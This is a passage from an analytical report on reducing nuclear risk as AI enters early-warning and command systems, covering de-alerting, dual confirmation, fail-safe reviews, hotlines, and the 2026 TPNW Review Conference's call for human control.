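The fear that AI will expose submarines and mobile launchers could make governments less willing to take this step.

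### Lowering alert levels

A government can also make a hasty launch physically impossible. Crews might store warheads apart from their missiles, or disable the missiles in a way that takes hours or days to undo. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and several hundred older missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps. Inspectors could check some of these measures, and a rival would find those more convincing than a change in launch plans.

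Taking missiles off alert creates a risk in a crisis, when each side may want them ready again. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration argued that lowering alert levels could give an enemy a reason to attack before the United States had finished raising them again. Each government would see the other's preparations and might mistake them for the start of an attack. AI that detected these preparations sooner could give diplomats more time, or it could cause both sides to start rushing to ready their missiles earlier.

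Governments could avoid much of this danger by taking only silo-based missiles off alert and keeping submarines ready. An enemy would then gain little by striking during the preparations. The measure suits countries that trust their submarines, such as the United States, better than those that rely mainly on land-based missiles.

### Second sources and fail-safe reviews

American procedure already requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, which takes minutes but screens out false alarms. Because of AI, the rule must also cover software, so that either the two assessments come from different models trained on different data or people make one of them without AI. None of the seven governments has publicly promised this.

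An enemy could exploit such a rule by blinding the satellites or jamming the radars so that the second confirmation never arrives. But this matters mainly to a state that intends to launch on warning, because a state prepared to wait loses only information. The rule is therefore much easier to adopt once a government has given up launching on warning.

A second source of data could also come from abroad. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where their officers would share data on missile launches, but they never opened it. Officers would have reason to distrust data from a country that seemed to be attacking them, but less reason to distrust its data about a third country's rocket, such as the one launched from Norway in 1995.

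The Stockholm Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts examine the safety, security and reliability of a country's nuclear weapons and the systems around them. Congress ordered a US review in its defence law for 2022. A review can find faults before they cause alarms, though it can't lengthen a missile's flight time. Before June 1980, reviewers might well have asked why NORAD's test message looked like an attack warning, or why its staff couldn't see what they were sending. Today they could ask whether two warning systems rely on the same model.

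A review makes no weapon less ready, so deterrence gives governments little reason to refuse one. They worry instead about disclosing weaknesses. This is sensible, because in the crisis game by Schneider and colleagues, the players who could attack an opponent's command system were the greater danger. A government can keep the findings secret and still fix the faults, but other states then have to trust that it has made the repairs.

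The Stockholm Initiative also asks nuclear-weapon states not to attack or interfere with one another's nuclear command systems. Leaders who lose their sensors or communications have less information and more reason to fear that time is running out. Military planners have reason to object because the same satellites and command posts often direct conventional forces, so a promise to spare them would protect some of the most valuable targets in a conventional war. A narrower promise covering only early-warning satellites and radars would restrict planners less and still protect the systems that a leader facing a possible missile attack needs most.

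### Crisis hotlines

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, because messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets a government explain an accident, announce that a launch is a test, or ask what the other side's forces are doing. In a crisis that lasts for days, it provides the opportunity for de-escalation that Fausto feared losing. It also helps with a problem from Payne's games, in which the models never told their opponents that a move had been an accident.

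A hotline is much less useful after a missile warning. A government that had launched a surprise attack would deny it and might use the conversation to delay retaliation. A leader who plans to launch on warning therefore can't safely wait for an answer, unlike one who plans to absorb the first strike before retaliating.

A call between governments can also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

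## What the treaty's First Review Conference decided

None of the governments that could take these steps attended the TPNW's First Review Conference, held at UN headquarters in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty requires a review conference five years after it enters into force and every six years after that. ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference* described the meeting's task as checking progress on the treaty's goals, including the Vienna Action Plan, a list of 50 actions that the parties adopted at their first meeting in 2022. Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presided.

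On the last day, the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The declaration includes a short passage on AI. Kawasaki lists progress on gender, recruiting states, helping victims and verifying disarmament, but not on AI.

### Who was there

Lederer's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds 75 parties, 26 states that have signed but not ratified, and 46 observers to reach a total of almost 150 of the UN's 193 members. That probably overstates attendance. Lederer seems to assume that every party and signatory attended, but only 55 parties went to the previous meeting in March 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty also classes signatories that have not ratified as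 observers, so the 46 may include some of the 26.

The number of observers had risen by about half, from 31 in 2025. Mabhongo told reporters that participation showed growing interest in the threat from nuclear weapons. A few days before the opening, Kawasaki reported that Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, was sending the deputy speaker of its lower house as an observer. Observers can speak but take no part in decisions, and they accept no obligations by attending.

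### The passage on AI

The passage contains a warning and a request. Lederer quotes the parties as warning that building AI and other new technologies into nuclear command and early-warning systems could "elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons".

The passage includes early warning, so it covers software used to warn a leader of an attack as well as any software involved in the launch. The Chinese and Indian pledges of human control do not extend to early warning. The phrase "other new technologies" makes the warning broader but vaguer. The passage does not distinguish between an old program that merges radar data and a language model that drafts options for a president, though the two are very different.

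The parties say that AI "could" raise the risk, which is a claim about what is possible, like Fausto's at the forum. They do not say that AI has already raised it, so their claim is more cautious than the Nobel laureates' in July. They also don't explain how the risk would rise. Their wording could cover a faster war, a false alarm that officers trust too much, or a rival's fear for its submarines, and each calls for a different remedy.

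*Akahata*, which gives a fuller account of the request in Japanese, reports that the parties asked the nuclear-armed states for measures to ensure sufficient and effective human control, so that they do not leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI. This goes a little further than asking for another statement of principle, because it calls for action. The parties did not say which measures would be enough or who would check them, and they set no deadline.

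The request also seems narrower than the warning. The warning covers the whole process from sensor to order, while the request's stated purpose is to keep AI from making the final decision. A hurried president who relies on a software summary would still satisfy both that purpose and the national pledges. It is less clear whether that president would have "effective" control. A government that wanted to raise the issue of decision time could use that word to argue that nobody effectively controls a decision without time to check the information behind it. That reading would be reasonable, but the nuclear-armed states could reject it.

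Neither Lederer nor *Akahata* reports any mention of decision time, the subject of Fausto's argument, in the conference's conclusions. The General Assembly had mentioned "shortened action and response windows" a year earlier in the preamble to resolution 80/23, which Mexico helped write.

One possible reason is that the parties want to abolish nuclear weapons, and asking for more time to decide can sound like accepting that a leader may decide to use them. Supporters of the ban have long worried that measures to make nuclear weapons safer also make them look more legitimate. But the same objection applies to human control, which the parties did ask for. A simpler explanation is that "human control" was already a familiar diplomatic phrase, while nobody has agreed on how many minutes a leader should have.

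The reported passage contains no commitment by the parties on AI. They have no nuclear command systems to change, but they could have made a promise about helping others. The treaty forbids them to help anyone do what it bans, and a party could interpret this to mean that companies on its territory may not supply software or data for another state's nuclear warning system. Such a rule would be hard to apply because the same satellite images and cloud services have many civilian uses, but it would at least bind governments that had agreed to it.

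The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement that Libby Flatoff prepared for the conference, had urged the parties to take a more specific step and demand that the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT start technical talks on reducing the risks of AI in nuclear systems and in systems with both nuclear and conventional uses. The five would report regularly on their progress. Officers in such talks could discuss how long a check takes and which sensors must agree, without first settling what human control means. But the proposal leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and short missile flight times make decision time a particularly serious problem for India and Pakistan.

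### Why this conference could agree

The NPT conference in May had failed to agree on similar language. A proposal that people must keep control of nuclear command, control and communications began with unusually broad support, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, backed some version of it. Cambodia stressed that no state could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and the text was dropped.

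Russia removed the language from the NPT draft before that conference failed to reach consensus on a final document. Its objection is odd because, in its own report to the same conference, Russia said that human judgment plays a decisive role in the nuclear field. A government can hold both positions if it thinks its practice is already sound and doesn't want other states to monitor it.

A little over six months later, the TPNW parties agreed by consensus on human control. Consensus was possible because Russia and the other nuclear-armed states were absent. It is good evidence of what 75 non-nuclear states want, but gives little indication of whether a nuclear-armed state would accept the same words in a negotiation.

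### Earlier declarations and the scientists

The declaration of March 2025 focused on deterrence. Acheson (2025), in *Disarming Deterrence to Save the World*, called the united rejection of deterrence theory the meeting's clearest outcome apart from its formal decisions. The parties wrote that deterrence "is posited on the very existence of nuclear risk". They meant that a threat deters only if someone might carry it out, so a policy built on such threats can never remove the danger.

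That reasoning also applies to warning systems. A state that wants its threat to be believed keeps some weapons ready, and this readiness makes a false alarm dangerous. Defenders of deterrence can accept this but still argue that the risk of a mistake is smaller than the risk of a major war in a world without nuclear weapons. The 2025 argument gives no way to compare the two risks.

In an overview of the 2025 meeting, the Federation of American Scientists warned that AI and other emerging technologies create instability and raise the risk of miscalculation, at a time when nuclear-armed states were talking to each other less. The decisions listed in Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work* concerned how to organise work between meetings, the trust fund, and a review of the mandate of the treaty's Scientific Advisory Group, rather than AI.

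The parties set up that group in 2022 to advise them. According to Kawasaki, it has worked on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons and on scientific questions that arise under the treaty, such as those involved in disarmament. AI has not been its main subject, but its more general recommendations for the 2025 meeting, published in *Nuclear Ban Daily* (2025), may be its most useful contribution to the AI question. The group urged the parties to build their own capacity to analyse developments in nuclear forces and delivery systems, and to press the nuclear-armed states for more openness. It suggested that they could do this together in their regions or ask the General Assembly to commission studies. It pointed out that the last UN study of developments in nuclear weapons dated from 1991.

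A study like that could cover AI in early warning. It could collect what governments have published, ask each of them the same questions and compare estimates of how long each step takes. It could not discover what software a secret command post runs, but it would give diplomats better evidence than the general claims they now repeat. The General Assembly could approve it by majority vote, as it did in 2024 when it set up a panel of independent scientists on the effects of nuclear war despite opposition from Britain, France and Russia.

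Kawasaki expected the Review Conference to redefine the advisory group's role and renew its membership. If the parties want their next declaration on AI to go beyond a general warning, the group is the obvious body to ask.

### The other decisions

The parties rejected nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy" that creates "unacceptable nuclear risks", as quoted in Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They had also called it a "fallacy" in Vienna in 2022. They said that immediately ending reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines "is imperative".

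The parties agreed on a UN-managed programme for people harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. Lederer explains that it will match affected communities with offers of money from governments, private organisations and others. The programme therefore depends on these offers. An international trust fund would provide steadier support, but the parties postponed it and created a committee to work out its structure, management and financing. They already had a draft outline of the fund before the conference, so the delay is probably due more to disagreement about money and rules than to a lack of ideas.

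*Akahata* reports that the next meeting of the parties will run from 27 November to 1 December 2028 in New York, with Indonesia presiding. Two years is an ordinary interval for a disarmament treaty, but the AI models that armed forces use will have changed several times by then.

### Can a declaration change anything?

A political declaration does not bind even the states that adopt it, and opponents of the treaty have also acted to keep its rules from ever binding them. On the day the treaty was adopted in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. In 2020 NATO rejected any suggestion that the treaty contributes to customary international law, the rules that bind states because most states follow them as a legal duty. A state that consistently objects while such a rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it, so these statements had a legal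 purpose as well as a political one.

Supporters expect the treaty to work through stigma. If enough states, banks, voters and officials come to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate, it will be harder for a government to keep them, whether or not it has signed the treaty. Their usual example is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which the United States never joined, though it has hardly used such mines since. That example weakened when Washington sent landmines to Ukraine in 2024 and five European neighbours of Russia began leaving the ban in 2025. Governments that follow a norm in peacetime may abandon it when they feel threatened, which is also when decision time matters most.

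Kawasaki gives a small example of how a declaration can be useful in domestic politics. The declaration condemns rhetoric that could make the spread of nuclear weapons seem normal, and he immediately applied this to a debate in Japan about relaxing the country's long-standing policy against allowing nuclear weapons on its territory. Campaigners in Britain or France could similarly use the AI passage to ask ministers what makes human control of their nuclear weapons effective. Ministers could answer that they promised human control in 2022 and that the details are secret.

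The Arms Control Association supports disarmament, so its doubts are more telling than NATO's. In her statement, Flatoff credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but told the delegates that it had "not put adequate pressure" on nuclear-weapon states to disarm. She listed developments of the past five years that had occurred despite the treaty, including threats to use nuclear weapons, threats to resume testing and rapidly rising spending. We can't tell from the record whether things would have been worse without the treaty, as supporters could argue.

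Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, thought the conference had already influenced two nuclear-armed states. She told a news conference that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and that France had expanded its compensation law for test victims that same week. She said both governments knew this was a key issue for the conference.

Both steps have causes older than the conference, although the timing fits. British veterans had campaigned for decades and had taken the Ministry of Defence to court. France passed its compensation law in 2010, people in French Polynesia had long complained that it excluded too many victims, and a French parliamentary inquiry recommended changing it in June 2025. Parliaments also rarely expand a law within a week. The parties had set the conference date in March 2025, so either government could have had it in mind when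 planning an announcement, but Parke's remarks show at most that the governments knew about it. A minister citing the conference, or papers showing that officials moved a decision forward because of it, would be better evidence. Without that, she can fairly claim only that years of campaigning, some of it by people who also support the treaty, helped bring about both steps.

We would learn little about AI even from a proven link. Test veterans and people in Polynesia can testify, sue and vote, and anyone can see whether compensation arrives. No comparable group exists to press claims over a shorter decision time in a nuclear command post. If a government cut the time for checking an alarm from six minutes to three, outsiders would probably learn of it only after something had gone wrong.
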